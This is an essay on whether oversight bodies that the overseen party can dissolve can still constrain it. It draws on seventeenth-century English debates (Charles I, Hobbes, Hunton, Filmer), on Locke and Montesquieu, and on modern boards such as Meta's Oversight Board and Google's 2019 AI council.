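# Whether Oversight Bodies That the Overseen Party Can Dissolve Can Constrain It

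## What it means for an oversight body to be dissolvable

An oversight body is an assembly, board, trust, auditor or watchdog whose task is to check a ruler, a government or a company (the overseen party). Many such bodies last only as long as the overseen party lets them. Kings called and dismissed parliaments, and some companies today fund and write the rules for the boards that review their conduct. Political thinkers have long disagreed about whether such a body can check anyone. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes held that whoever may dissolve a body controls it. Defenders of the mixed constitution, which divides power among several parts so that each can check the others, held that even a body the overseen party can dissolve can restrain it.

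In 1626 Charles I of England bargained for some weeks with a parliament he could dissolve at will. He needed money for war abroad. The House of Commons had voted him some, but members would bring in the bill only after he had answered their grievances, and they were investigating his favourite, the Duke of Buckingham. On 29 March Charles summoned both Houses to Whitehall, where his Lord Keeper, speaking for him, gave the Commons until Saturday to offer more money without conditions. If they did not, the king could not promise that they would sit any longer. Charles then told them that parliaments were "altogether in my power for their Calling, Sitting, and Dissolution", according to Rushworth's *Historical Collections*, a seventeenth-century compilation of state papers. He later sent Buckingham to explain that he would not hold them to the deadline, but he still dissolved the parliament in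 June.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside experts who would meet four times that year to consider hard questions about its use of artificial intelligence, including facial recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) introduced the members. Nine days later, Google ended the council in a note at the top of the same announcement and said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

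Charles and Google each had the right to dissolve its oversight body, but they differed in how much they would lose by doing so, whether in money, staff, trust, legal standing or public support. Charles had no other undisputed source of the taxes he wanted, while Google could get advice from almost anyone.

### Six powers under one word

Calling a body "dissolvable" conflates at least six powers that the overseen party may hold over it: convening it, appointing its members, removing them, funding it, amending its charter, and dissolving it. Dissolving a body means ending it, whether or not anyone then chooses a new one. Proroguing a body, which means suspending its sittings without ending it, is closely related to the power to convene. In practice, the overseen party often holds some of these powers without the others. Charles, for example, could decide when the Commons met but did not choose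 its members.

Political scientists who measure the strength of parliaments score these powers separately. *The Fish-Kroenig Legislative Powers Survey* (Fish and Kroenig, 2016) uses 32 yes-or-no items. One is whether the legislature is immune from dissolution by the executive. Others are whether it controls the money for its own operation, whether the executive can appoint any of its members, whether it is regularly in session, and whether it can change the constitution alone. The original index weights every item equally, so immunity from dissolution adds as much to a parliament's score as a personal secretary for each member. Equal weighting is hard to defend, and for *Measuring legislative power*, Chernykh, Doyle and Power asked 296 political scientists to reweight the items.

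Dissolution is itself a matter of degree. Goplerud and Schleiter, in *An Index of Assembly Dissolution Powers*, score it from 0 to 10 for each political actor in 39 parliamentary democracies, with this formula:

Score = 10 × agenda role × trigger × collective action × time barriers × conditionality

Each factor equals 1 where the constitution sets no limit and falls below 1 where it does. The factor for collective action is 0.85 if the cabinet must decide jointly, and every other actor whose consent is necessary halves the score. The German chancellor can ask for a dissolution only after the assembly has defeated the government in a confidence vote, and the president must then agree. Because the assembly and the president must both consent, the score falls from the maximum of 10 to 2.5. British prime ministers between 1945 and 2011 score 10, and Norway scores 0 because nobody can dissolve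 its parliament early.

These scores may not carry over to other bodies. In the countries that Goplerud and Schleiter cover, dissolution leads to an election, so the voters decide what comes next. By contrast, Charles could leave England without a parliament, and Google did not replace its council.

Among company boards, the Oversight Board of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shows most clearly how unevenly a body can be exposed to the company it oversees. Its members are outside experts who make binding decisions about content on Meta's platforms and recommend policy. Under Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the company picked the first few members, who helped choose others; after that, the board leads the selection and a trust formally appoints members. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) gives the power of dismissal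 to the trustees, rather than to the company as outsiders had feared. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Under Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019), a majority of the individual trustees can amend the charter only with the consent of both the company and a majority of the board's members.

The Oversight Board's weak point is its funding. Its charter (2023) provides for an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot simply take back what it has paid in, but the trust does not oblige Meta to keep paying. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* relays a report by the newsletter Platformer that Meta considered ending its funding in the spring of 2026. In May, Meta added $13 million to keep the board running through 2028. Its previous commitment, made in 2024, was at least $30 million a year for three years, according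 to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

An overseen party that can remove an oversight body's members may not need to abolish the body. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, had a reputation for independence, but its members had no removal protection, meaning that no legal rule limited the grounds or procedure for dismissing them. In January 2025, on his third day in office, President Trump told three of them to resign or be fired, according to *Testing the Independence Hypothesis* (2025).

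| Power of the overseen party | A body exposed to it | A body wholly or largely safe from it |
|---|---|---|
| Convene | Parliament under Charles I | Meta's Oversight Board, to which users can bring cases |
| Appoint | Google's 2019 council | Meta's Oversight Board, after its first members |
| Remove | US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Meta's Oversight Board |
| Fund | Meta's Oversight Board | The senate of republican Rome, which ran the treasury |
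| Amend the charter | Google's 2019 council | Meta's Oversight Board, whose members must agree |
| Dissolve | Parliament under Charles I | Norway's parliament |

An overseen party that holds several of these powers can also reconstitute a body by keeping its name and changing its members, powers or rules. Outsiders may then be unable to tell whether the body still exists. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks, and had moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied this and pointed to research leaders in each risk area who answered to its head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), so both accounts could describe the same reorganisation.

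### Polybius and the tribune who could stop the senate

The classic account of the mixed constitution comes from Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC. In Book VI of his *Histories* (chapters 11 to 18), he described Rome during the war with Hannibal. Two consuls, elected for a year, commanded the armies. The senate controlled revenue and spending and dealt with foreign embassies. The people awarded offices, approved or rejected laws, tried the most serious cases and decided on war and peace. Polybius wrote that Rome would seem a monarchy to someone who looked only at the consuls, an aristocracy to someone who looked only at the senate, and a democracy to someone who looked only at the people, and that not even a Roman could say for certain which it was.

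In his account, no part mastered the rest because each needed the others. A consul in the field had almost unlimited authority, but his legions needed the senate's consent for food, clothing and pay. The senate also decided whether he kept his command when his year ended, and whether to fund a triumph, the procession that displayed a general's victories to the city. The people could annul his treaties, and he had to account to them for his conduct when he left office.

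The people also had reasons to be careful with the senate and the consuls. Many of them lived off public contracts for buildings, harbours, mines and farmland, and the senate could give a contractor more time or release him from work that had proved impossible. Senators judged most of the larger civil suits, and in war every citizen served under the consuls.

The senate could not complete an inquiry into a capital crime against the state unless the people confirmed its decree, and only the people could pass or reject a law that reduced the senate's authority. Most important, in Polybius's view, a single tribune could intervene to stop the senate from reaching a final decision on anything, or even from meeting. The tribunes were magistrates who had to act as the people decreed.

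Power over a body's sittings was therefore part of the theory of the mixed constitution from the start, but Polybius did not conclude that it made the senate subordinate to the tribunes. A tribune could stop the senate from meeting, but he could not do its work, which included paying the army and granting extensions to contractors. His power was also narrower than the one Charles claimed, because he stopped meetings and did not dismiss the senators permanently. Polybius's reasoning applies only to the extent that each side depends on the other, so it does not apply to a body like Google's council, which supplied nothing Google needed.

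There is also reason to discount Polybius's optimism a little. He described the republic at what he considered its best, and the needs he listed did not stop the consul Sulla from marching his army on Rome in 88 BC, about a generation after Polybius died.

### What counts as constraint

An oversight body constrains the overseen party if that party acts differently from how it would have acted without the body. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what the party would have done otherwise. According to Social Media Today, Meta's Oversight Board has made more than 300 recommendations, and Meta has carried out 75 per cent of them. The board could still be constraining Meta very little, rather than a great deal, if Meta would have made most of the changes anyway or if the board tended to recommend what it expected Meta to accept.

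An oversight body can also change the overseen party's conduct without improving it. For example, a government may bypass parliament by moving a decision somewhere parliament cannot reach. Parliament has then changed how the government acts, but the decision itself may be the same as it would have been otherwise.

An oversight body can change conduct by blocking, delaying, exposing or advising, and the threat of dissolution affects each differently. Blocking means withholding consent that the overseen party needs, as the Commons could withhold supply, the money that a parliament grants to a government. This works only while the body exists and its consent is still needed. Delay hurts the overseen party most when it is short of time. In 1626 the Commons held back their grant while they waited for the king's answers, and the Lord Keeper complained that the affairs in question could "endure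 no longer delay".

Exposure is harder to undo. In April 2025 the Oversight Board publicly rebuked Meta for "hastily" dismantling its fact-checking operation in the United States, a change that Meta had begun in January. The rebuke came too late to block anything, but Meta could not have retracted it by closing the board. Advice is the weakest of the four, since the overseen party may ignore it and lose only the benefit of the advice. The Lord Keeper told the Commons that the king knew the difference "betwixt Council and Controlling", meaning that Parliament might speak freely as his council but was not to control him. Google's council only ever had an advisory role.

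### The body that nobody has dissolved

All the evidence on this question shares one difficulty, which is that the same record can have several explanations. Suppose an assembly has sat for fifty years and the ruler has never dissolved it. He may give way whenever it objects. Its members may never object because they expect him to dissolve it if they do, which is called anticipatory restraint. Or the two may simply have agreed throughout. If an assembly that the ruler heeds and an assembly that never objects each have a 95 per cent chance of lasting another decade, then learning that an assembly lasted the decade doesn't change the odds between those two explanations.

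Meta may have renewed funding for its Oversight Board because closing it would have harmed the company too much, or because the board caused too little trouble to be worth closing.

Dissolutions are not much easier to interpret. If a ruler closes an assembly even though doing so hurts him, that is evidence that it was obstructing him, so a dissolved body may have been a more serious check than one that survived. Yet some dissolutions have nothing to do with oversight. Goplerud and Schleiter find that governments with the power to call early elections, and prime ministers above all, gain votes by using it, so they have reason to dissolve even a compliant parliament. They also argue that a leader who can time elections affects bargaining over policy even without calling one, so a count of dissolutions misses part of the power's effect.

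An oversight body's legal protections also do not show how it will act in practice. Statutes have protected many American officials from dismissal at will, but Bloomberg Law's *Legal Debate on Agency Independence Matters, Now More Than Ever* (2025) judges that this protection historically had little effect on how they behaved. The boards of AI developers raise the same problem, and Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) distinguishes the legal right to intervene from its actual use.

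Philosophical argument can clarify what a right to dissolve an oversight body implies, and formal models can specify when a ruler gains by leaving the body alone. The history of open clashes shows what rulers did when they closed such a body and what they lost by it. Cross-country statistics and experiments offer comparisons that a single case cannot. Court rulings and AI developers' governing documents show who may lawfully end a body, and the record of the developers' disputes shows whether those rules held under pressure.

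## The English debate of the 1640s on whether dissolving means controlling

On 1 June 1642 the Houses of Parliament sent Charles I nineteen demands. He had left London in January, and both sides were gathering forces. The Houses asked to approve his privy councillors, his great officers of state and the commanders of his forts, as well as the tutors and marriages of his children. They also asked him to accept the militia arrangements they had made without his consent. On 18 June Charles refused the demands that touched his power, and he published the demands with his answer as *Propositions Made by Both Houses of Parliament* (1642).

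The answer is the best-known royal defence of the mixed constitution. In it, Charles wrote that England combined monarchy, aristocracy and democracy, and that king, Lords and Commons made the laws jointly, each with a free vote. The king governed under those laws, chose officers and judges, made war and peace, and could pardon offenders. Only the Commons could propose taxes. They could also impeach anyone who broke the law for his own ends, even if the king had commanded it, and the Lords tried those cases. Charles concluded that the Houses already had power "more than sufficient to prevent and restrain the power of Tyrannie".

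Charles's statement is a weaker endorsement of dissolvable checks than it looks, because the parliament whose powers he called sufficient was one he could no longer dissolve. Just before the statement, he reminded the Houses that he had agreed to call a parliament every three years and not to dissolve it in its first fifty days. He had also given up his right to dissolve the parliament then sitting. He described these concessions as ways of "better enabling" the Houses to do their work, and so accepted that limits on dissolution made a parliament a stronger check.

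Charles I also argued that a parliament could restrain ministers when it was not in session. The Houses wanted to approve his appointments, and he replied that they did not need to, because the prospect of a parliament every three years would make ministers careful and make him careful whom he chose. This argument depends on the parliament's return being certain, since a minister has less to fear from an assembly that the king may never call again.

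Charles also showed how highly he rated a veto when he explained why he would not share appointments. If the Houses could reject every name he proposed, he wrote, his power to nominate would not be worth the trouble of using. He would have preferred to let them nominate while he approved, though he refused both arrangements. By the same reasoning, the Houses' power to refuse a law or a tax was substantial, even though they could not govern.

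It is doubtful how much of this Charles believed. Two moderate advisers, Sir John Colepeper and Viscount Falkland, wrote the answer for him. Joyce Lee Malcolm, who edited it for *The Struggle for Sovereignty*, a collection of tracts from the period, thinks it unclear whether he read the passage that made the king one of three estates. She also finds that parts of the answer do not match what he said before or afterwards. He also had a reason to call the Houses' existing powers sufficient, since he was refusing them more. The answer is better evidence of what a moderate royalist could defend in public than of what the king thought.

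### Whether a summons makes the authority the king's

Henry Ferne, a royalist clergyman, took a harder line in *The Resolving of Conscience* (1642). He accepted that the law limited a subject's duty to obey, and he allowed subjects to petition the king, refuse unlawful commands and refuse him money. But he held that neither subjects nor their representatives in Parliament could use force. Much of the best evidence on how the argument developed comes from Philip Hunton, another clergyman, who answered Ferne point by point in *A Treatise of Monarchy* (1643).

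In one argument, Ferne compared Parliament with the Roman senate. When St Paul told Christians not to resist the higher powers, Rome had a standing senate that had not long before held supreme power. Ferne thought the senate had a better claim to resist an emperor than Parliament had to resist a king, yet Paul's rule still bound it. Hunton replied that by Paul's time the senators had sworn complete subjection to the emperor, who asked for their consent only as a matter of form. The senate, though nobody dismissed it, had become weaker than Parliament, which met only when the king called it.

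A more direct argument concerned where the Houses got their authority. Hunton thought the royalist case strong enough to set out at length:

- Parliament was the king's court, and his other courts used power that came from him.
- The king called Parliament and dissolved it.
- Everyone in it had sworn an oath that acknowledged him as supreme.

If the conclusion follows, the Houses had roughly the same relationship to Charles as his judges did. They could advise him and act in his name, but they could not be his equals, and any power they used against him would be his own. Hunton saw that this would undermine the mixed constitution, because he thought a power borrowed from the king could not sensibly limit him.

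Charles Herle, a clergyman on Parliament's side, denied in *A Fuller Answer* (1642) that the power to dissolve Parliament gave the king control over it. He argued that members of Parliament were the king's subjects individually, but not when assembled in their Houses. The Houses were coordinate with the king, meaning that they shared in government with him and did not hold their share from him. Herle took even the word "peers" to imply that the Lords were the king's companions in governing. On this account, the king's power to summon and dissolve the Houses does not show that their authority came from him.

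Herle went further and gave the two Houses the final judgement on what the laws meant, what dangers the country faced and how to prevent them. He told the people to accept that judgement. Hunton thought this replaced one unchecked party with another. He also noticed that Herle was claiming a power for the Houses similar to the one the king had won in the Ship Money case, over a tax that Charles had levied without Parliament. The judges in that case had held that the king could tax his subjects in times of danger and was the sole judge of the danger, and Parliament's supporters had objected to the ruling.

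### Hunton's distinction between existence and authority

Hunton wanted to keep the king's right to dissolve Parliament without making Parliament's authority derivative. He did it by imagining how a people might have designed the English constitution:

1. The nobles and commons accept one sovereign and his heirs, who must govern by certain fundamental laws.
2. They keep a share in making any new law, so that nothing binds them without their agreement.
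3. The commons are too numerous to meet, so their towns and other corporations send deputies.
4. The country needs new laws only from time to time, and a permanent assembly would look like a government with three heads. The Houses therefore meet only when there is occasion.
5. The king has to govern by the laws and should know best when new ones are necessary. The designers give him the power to summon, adjourn and dismiss the Houses.
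6. Later kings, who dislike having their government examined, call the Houses less often than they should. The law then sets a time within which a parliament must meet.

From the first five steps Hunton concluded that the Houses depended on the king for their existence but not for their authority. The king decided when they met, but once sitting they needed no further commission from him and acted by powers the original constitution had given them. Similarly, a chairman who may call and close a committee's meetings does not give the members their right to vote.

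Hunton's conclusion about dissolution was therefore almost the opposite of the royalists'. Earlier in the book he had asked what makes a mixed government a monarchy when the king shares supreme power with others. Part of his answer was that the king can call and dissolve the other estates. On this view, the power to dissolve gave the king precedence over the other estates, but they could still have a real share of supreme power.

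The imagined founding proves little about English history. Robert Filmer, a royalist landowner, complained in *The Anarchy of a Limited or Mixed Monarchy* (1648) that Hunton could not name any nation that had ever lived under such a government. The distinction still holds, because a body can owe its meetings to one source and its powers to another whatever happened in the past. But whether the Houses' powers really were independent of the king is a historical question, and Hunton's better evidence on it was the wording of statutes, which the king enacted "by the Authority of the Lords and Commons" as well as by his own.

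Hunton's own defense of armed resistance raises a more serious difficulty. He argued that a power does not restrain a ruler if it can restrain him "no longer nor otherwise" than he wills, and that such a ruler might as well be left to his own will. Hunton thought Ferne's peaceful remedies failed this test. People can pray and petition under even the most absolute monarch. If one subject refuses an unlawful order, the king will find another who obeys. And a king whose agents can take his subjects' money need not care whether they vote to grant it.

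The same principle, applied to dissolution, counts against Hunton's own account of the constitution. If the king may dismiss the Houses whenever he likes, they can restrain him only as long as he lets them sit, even if their authority is entirely their own.

Hunton answered this problem in two ways. The first was the legal deadline in his sixth step, which brings a parliament back whether or not the king wants it. The second was force. He thought the Houses could fight the king's agents, though never the king in person, to stop them from overthrowing the constitution. He counted the "long and purposed disuse of Parliaments" among the schemes that tended to overthrow it, so a king could endanger the constitution by how he used a lawful power.

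Hunton's appeal to force depends on the Houses taking command of the kingdom's arms by a temporary ordinance, but he did not address the problem that Houses the king has dissolved cannot pass one. They could pass one in 1642 because Charles had already given up his right to dissolve them, which is partly why Hunton's remedy was available in the war he was writing about.

### Who decides when king and Houses disagree

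Hunton conceded that no legal judge could settle a dispute in which the Houses accused the king of breaking the constitution and he denied it. He called such a dispute the "fatal disease" of mixed governments. A foreign judge would end the country's freedom. If the king judged his own conduct, he would be free of all law, and the monarchy would be absolute. If the people or their representatives judged him, they would hold supreme power and he would no longer be a monarch.

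He nevertheless advised people to put up with minor breaches. If a breach threatened the constitution itself, the accusing side had to make the danger evident to everyone, and each person then had to support the side his conscience judged to be right. He regarded the Houses' votes as the opinion of well-placed observers, which no one was obliged to accept.

Filmer turned this concession against the whole theory. He argued that a king who judges himself is not limited, that a king judged by the people is not a king, and that if nobody judges, "farewell all government". Separating grave breaches from minor ones would not help, because a king who may govern only by law subverts that arrangement with any breach, however small. He also objected that Hunton's appeal to conscience made every man a judge in his own cause after hearing only one side, which is the anarchy in the title of Filmer's tract.

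Filmer also denied that the power to summon, which Hunton had treated as a mark of kingship, could keep a mixed government a monarchy. He answered that a king who calls others to share supreme power stops being a monarch by doing so. On this argument, if the people whom the king summons have a real share in supreme power, the country is not a monarchy, and if they have none, it is not mixed.

This is a good argument about the word "monarchy", which Filmer defined as government by one person alone, but it does not show that a king who shares power in Hunton's sense will be unrestrained. Filmer came closer to that question when he dismissed a veto as "only a power to hinder an Act from being done". Such a power is of little use for governing, but it may be all that is needed to stop a king from taxing without consent. Charles's refusal to nominate officers for others to approve suggests that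 he understood the value of a veto.

Filmer's demand for a final judge also applies to his own solution, a king accountable to no human judge. In any quarrel with a subject, the king decides his own case. This gives the country a decision but does nothing to make it correct, which is what the subject was complaining about.

Hunton's best reply to the lack of a judge between king and Parliament was that if the country can tolerate leaving a dispute undecided, it should stay undecided, with each side suspending the other's power. The constitution can then work through deadlock, and the outcome depends on who is able to wait. If the king needs a new tax and the Commons refuse, he goes without. If the Commons want him to dismiss a minister and he refuses, the minister stays. Dissolving Parliament ends the argument but does not change who wins in either case. Hunton's scheme fails when one side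 cannot tolerate the deadlock, and in 1642 neither side thought it could.

### Hobbes on the sleeping assembly

Thomas Hobbes approached dissolution by asking where sovereignty lies when an assembly is not meeting. Chapter 7, section 16 of his *De Cive* (Paris, 1642) considers a people that elects a king for a limited time, such as his lifetime. Where sovereignty lies then depends on what the people arrange before they disperse.

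If the people have fixed a time and place to meet after the king's death, they are sovereign throughout his reign and he has only the use of their power. If they may also meet by right during his reign, he is their chief officer and they can remove him. But if they can meet only when he calls them, they no longer exist as a body that can act, and sovereignty is entirely his. Even a promise to call them makes no difference, because the body he made it to exists again only if he chooses to revive it.

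Hobbes compared the time between an assembly's meetings to a king's sleep. A sleeping king gives no orders but is still king, and an assembly keeps its power between meetings if it has a right to meet again. An assembly that disperses without that right loses its power, as a king would if he never woke.

This test concerns the right to reassemble, so it is narrower than the claim that whoever may dissolve a body controls it. A king might be able to end today's sitting but have no power to prevent another next year. If Charles had only promised to call a parliament every three years, then by Hobbes's argument, the promise would have been worthless. The Triennial Act, which he conceded in 1641, also let others issue the summons if the king did not.

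Richard Tuck named *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016) after Hobbes's comparison, which he reads as a serious account of how a people can remain sovereign while someone else governs from day to day. A reader who starts from *Leviathan* (1651) may doubt that Hobbes wanted to recommend this arrangement, since he used the comparison to show how easily a people gives its sovereignty away. On either reading, a sovereign assembly in *De Cive* can survive the end of its sitting, and it loses sovereignty only when it no longer has the right to meet.

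Hobbes was harder on parliaments in *Leviathan*. In chapter 19 he argues that a king whom others may limit is not sovereign, because those who may limit him are above him. He describes members of the English Parliament as men the people sent at the king's command to carry petitions and, if he allowed it, to give advice. In chapter 22 he writes that deputies summoned by a sovereign represent the people only on the matters he puts to them, and that their assembly is dissolved once he declares that he has no more matters for them. Hobbes reasons that if they represented the people without limit, there would be two sovereigns over the same people.

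The best-known passage is in chapter 26. Hobbes was answering lawyers who said that only Parliament could control the common law. That is true, he replied, only where Parliament is sovereign and nobody else may assemble or dissolve it. If someone else has a right to dissolve it, "there is a right also to controule them", and so to control whatever they control. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

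1. The king has a right to dissolve Parliament.
2. Whoever has a right to dissolve a body has a right to control it.
3. Therefore the king has a right to control Parliament.
4. Whoever has a right to control a body has a right to control whatever that body controls.
5. Therefore the king has a right to control what Parliament does to the law.
6. A sovereign's control of the law is subject to nobody else's control.
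7. Therefore Parliament is not sovereign.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Herle could not easily deny premise 1, at least for parliaments before 1641. Premise 6 is close to a definition. The argument depends most on premise 2, and Hobbes gave no separate argument for it in the passage.

### Testing the step from dissolving to controlling

Directing a body is a separate power from ending it, not a lesser degree of the same one. Premise 2 therefore cannot be defended by saying that a greater power includes a lesser one, so that a king who may end Parliament may also tell it what to decide. Charles could stop the Commons from acting by sending them home, but this gave him no right to their consent, and a tax needed their votes to be lawful. Hunton listed revenue among the five fundamental limits on the English crown, and he insisted that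 each of the three estates had to consent freely to a new law or tax.

The effect of dissolving Parliament depends on what the Houses are doing. Charles credited the Commons with two main protections against tyranny, the first say on taxes and the power to impeach. Dissolution ends an impeachment, because it removes both the accusers and the court, but it does not give the king a tax. When Charles dissolved the parliament of 1626, he stopped its pursuit of Buckingham but went without its money. Hobbes's premise is therefore close to the truth for inquiries and prosecutions, but false for anything the king needs Parliament to approve.

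Premise 4 has a similar problem, because dissolving a parliament did not reverse the laws it had made. Parliament had controlled the common law by joining with the king to pass statutes, and those statutes stayed in force after the members went home. A king who wanted to change one had to call a parliament again.

Hobbes answered this, also in chapter 26, by arguing that the true lawmaker is the person by whose authority a law continues to be law, whoever first made it. An old statute remains in force because the present sovereign lets it. So if the king is sovereign, he does control everything that past parliaments did. But this answer assumes that the king alone is sovereign, and the argument from dissolution was supposed to help show that Parliament was not sovereign.

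A better defence of premise 2 rests on Hobbes's belief that sovereignty cannot be divided. If one person or assembly must hold all the rights of sovereignty, and the right to dissolve Parliament is among them, whoever holds that right must also hold the right to control Parliament. Dissolution is then a sign of where sovereignty lies, not the means by which the king controls anyone. The reason Hobbes gave in chapter 22, that an unlimited assembly would be a second sovereign, fits this reading.

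It also makes the argument useless against Hunton, who denied that the king alone was sovereign. Hunton wrote that king, Lords and Commons acting together had as much power as the most absolute monarch. He could therefore agree with Hobbes that someone must be supreme, and answer that in England it was the three jointly. When the king dissolved the Houses, he suspended their joint power to make law until they met again, but he did not gain that power for himself.

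Yet a threat to dissolve can influence a vote even where there is no right to direct it. Members may want to keep sitting, to finish a bill or to have a grievance answered, and may make a concession to gain the time. The Lord Keeper's ultimatum in March 1626 was an attempt to get money in this way. Its force depended on whether the Commons believed Charles would rather lose the money than let them go on. Such a threat is more credible from a king who mainly wants an inquiry stopped than from one who is desperate for a grant. The power to dissolve can thus give a king some control over a body's decisions, though less than a right to command would. That control increases with what the members stand to lose and what the king stands to gain from a dissolution.

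The king might also bypass the veto, a possibility Hunton had raised against Ferne. The rule that taxes need consent outlasts a dissolution, but the people best placed to enforce it are no longer assembled. If officials will collect an unauthorised tax and subjects will pay it, the king can raise money without consent. Charles did this when he ruled without a parliament from 1629 to 1640. The strength of a veto therefore depends on people outside the assembly, including judges, tax collectors and taxpayers, as well as on how long the assembly may sit.

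Hobbes can keep his conclusion that a parliament which the king may dissolve is not sovereign, but he must either limit premise 2 to what dissolution actually stops or admit that it depends on sovereignty being indivisible. Either way, he has not shown that such a parliament restrains nobody, because a body can lack final authority and still hold something that the king cannot get without it. Filmer must give up the claim that every constitutional dispute needs a judge, since some end in a deadlock that both sides can tolerate.

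Herle can keep the independent authority of the Houses, but if he also gives them the final judgement he must give up the mixed constitution, because nothing then restrains the Houses. Hunton has the hardest choice, because he cannot hold all three of his views: that the Houses restrain the king by their own power, that the king may dismiss them whenever he likes, and that a restraint which lasts only as long as the restrained party wills is no restraint. He could have weakened the third view, since even a temporary refusal can make a king lose a war or a tax. Instead, he gave up the king's freedom to leave the Houses uncalled, and required a parliament within a set time. Locke later attacked the same freedom by treating the power to call and dismiss parliaments as a trust.

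## Locke, Montesquieu, Rousseau and Bagehot on calling and dismissing assemblies

### Locke on a power held in trust

John Locke accepted that an English king could lawfully call and dismiss parliaments, but he denied that this put the king above them. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), he called the power fiduciary, meaning that the king held it in trust for a purpose and would forfeit it by using it against that purpose. Similarly, a guardian who may sell a child's land to pay for her schooling does not own the land and may not sell it for his own profit.

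Locke's reasons for giving the king this power resemble Hunton's. The founders of a government could not foresee when an emergency would require a legislature, or how long its work would take. They therefore left the timing to the executive, who was always present and whose job was to watch over the public good. Locke adds that the reason for granting the power also limits it, so the king may send a parliament home when it has finished its work, but not because it is about to expose him.

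This means that a right to dissolve a body does not imply a right to control it, contrary to what Hobbes inferred. If the king may dismiss a parliament only for the public good, he exceeds his right when he dismisses one to frighten the next into obedience, even if he follows the proper procedure.

A limit on the king's right does not by itself stop a king who has soldiers. Locke wrote that an executive who uses force to keep the legislature from meeting, when the constitution or the public's needs require it to meet, is at war with the people, who may use force to restore the legislature. In chapter 19 of the treatise, he extended the argument to less obvious interference. He argued that a legislature needs freedom to debate and time to finish its business, and that a prince who takes these away ends the government even if the members still assemble.

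Locke did not think the legislature could enforce the trust on its own. It can replace an executive who has no part in making laws, but a king with a veto is subordinate to it only as far as he agrees to be, which Locke expected would be "but very little". Once the king dismisses its members, they are private persons. In chapter 14, Locke asked who should judge whether the king has used this power properly, and answered that "there can be no judge on earth" between an executive and a legislature that meets only when he calls it. The people can only "appeal to Heaven", by which he meant resistance.

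The check on the king therefore depends on people outside both bodies. Some of Locke's interpreters give the legislature a larger part. In *The Lockean Constitution* (2011), Jenkins, a legal scholar, argues that the executive's trust includes a duty to convene the legislature and then answer to it. On this reading, the legislature stands between the king and the people, who need to revolt only when it can no longer restrain him. Other scholars, whom Jenkins disputes, think Locke left it to the people alone to judge the use of extraordinary executive power.

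Jenkins's reading is well supported for most uses of that power. Locke let the legislature punish bad administration, and he said the people do not wrong a king by limiting his discretion by law. But the power to call parliaments is the hardest case for this reading, because a legislature that is not sitting cannot intervene. Jenkins also proposes that courts hold the executive to account, which he presents as a modification of Locke's scheme.

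The threat of resistance restrains a king more when people rebel easily. Locke answered the objection that his doctrine would cause constant rebellion by saying that people put up with great mistakes and many bad laws, and rise only when "a long train of abuses" shows them where their rulers are heading. This reluctance to rebel makes disorder less likely, but it also weakens the protection for any particular parliament, because a king who sends one home early or waits an extra year to call another probably won't provoke an armed revolt.

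Locke also insisted that people may act before a tyranny is complete, since a right to resist is worth little to those already in chains. But the evidence against a ruler is weakest when resistance would be easiest. Locke saw this himself under Charles II, who dissolved his last parliament in March 1681 and called no other before he died in 1685. A law of 1664 required a parliament at least every three years, yet there was no general rising.

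A king who summons parliament may also influence who sits in it. Locke complained that a ruined town with hardly a sheepfold left sent as many members to Parliament as a populous county. He thought the executive could correct this when calling a parliament by allotting members in proportion to population instead of by custom. Yet he also held that a prince who arbitrarily changes the electors, against the common interest and without the people's consent, has destroyed the legislature. The king could use the same power to make a parliament more representative or to change its membership in his favour, and again only the public could judge which he had done.

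### Montesquieu and the yearly grant

The French writer Montesquieu looked for a way to make a king return to his legislature every year without a rebellion. *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) describes the English constitution as the law established it, without asking whether it worked that way in practice.

Montesquieu thought that liberty would end if the legislature went a long time without sitting. Either nobody would make laws and the country would fall into anarchy, or the executive would make them and become absolute. But he did not want the legislature to sit permanently, because its members would find this tiresome and the executive would spend its time defending its powers instead of governing. He also thought that if the same legislature continued forever, replacing only members who died, the public would have no remedy once it became corrupt. When one legislature follows another,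 people who think badly of the present one can hope that the next will be better.

He then gave several reasons for letting the executive decide when the legislature meets and for how long:

- A body has no will until it has assembled, so it cannot decide to assemble.
- If only some members turned up, nobody could say whether they or the absent members were the real legislature.
- A legislature that alone could end its sittings might never do so, which would be dangerous if it tried to take over the executive's powers.
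- The executive knows best when circumstances require a meeting.

Montesquieu's two arguments about assembling show that something other than the legislature's own decision must bring it together, but a date fixed by law could do this, so they prove less than he wanted. A quorum rule would settle which members were the real legislature. His worry about endless sittings is more serious. What remained of the parliament that Charles I could not dissolve went on to abolish the monarchy. But a fixed term would deal with that too. The argument from circumstances is the best of the four, because a legislature may need to meet at times no one could set in advance, such as during an invasion. It justifies letting the executive call extra meetings, but not prevent regular ones.

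Under Montesquieu's safeguard, an executive that never called the legislature would run out of money and lose command of the armed forces. In Book XI, *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, he wrote that the legislature should grant taxes from year to year. If it granted them for ever, the executive "would be no longer dependent", even though the money had originally come from the legislature. He said the same of the command of fleets and armies.

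A permanent grant of money would undo more than the legislature's control of taxes:

1. The king can pay his officials and soldiers without another vote, so he has no financial reason to call the legislature.
2. If it does not meet, it cannot examine how he has carried out its laws, although Montesquieu gave it the right to do so.
3. It cannot impeach the ministers who advised him. Montesquieu held that the king's own person was sacred, so prosecuting ministers was the main way to punish abuses.
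4. The king can keep the laws he likes and ignore complaints about the rest, because nobody is in a position to make their repeal the price of a tax.

The legislature would still have each of these rights on paper, but without the need for money, it would no longer have occasion to use them.

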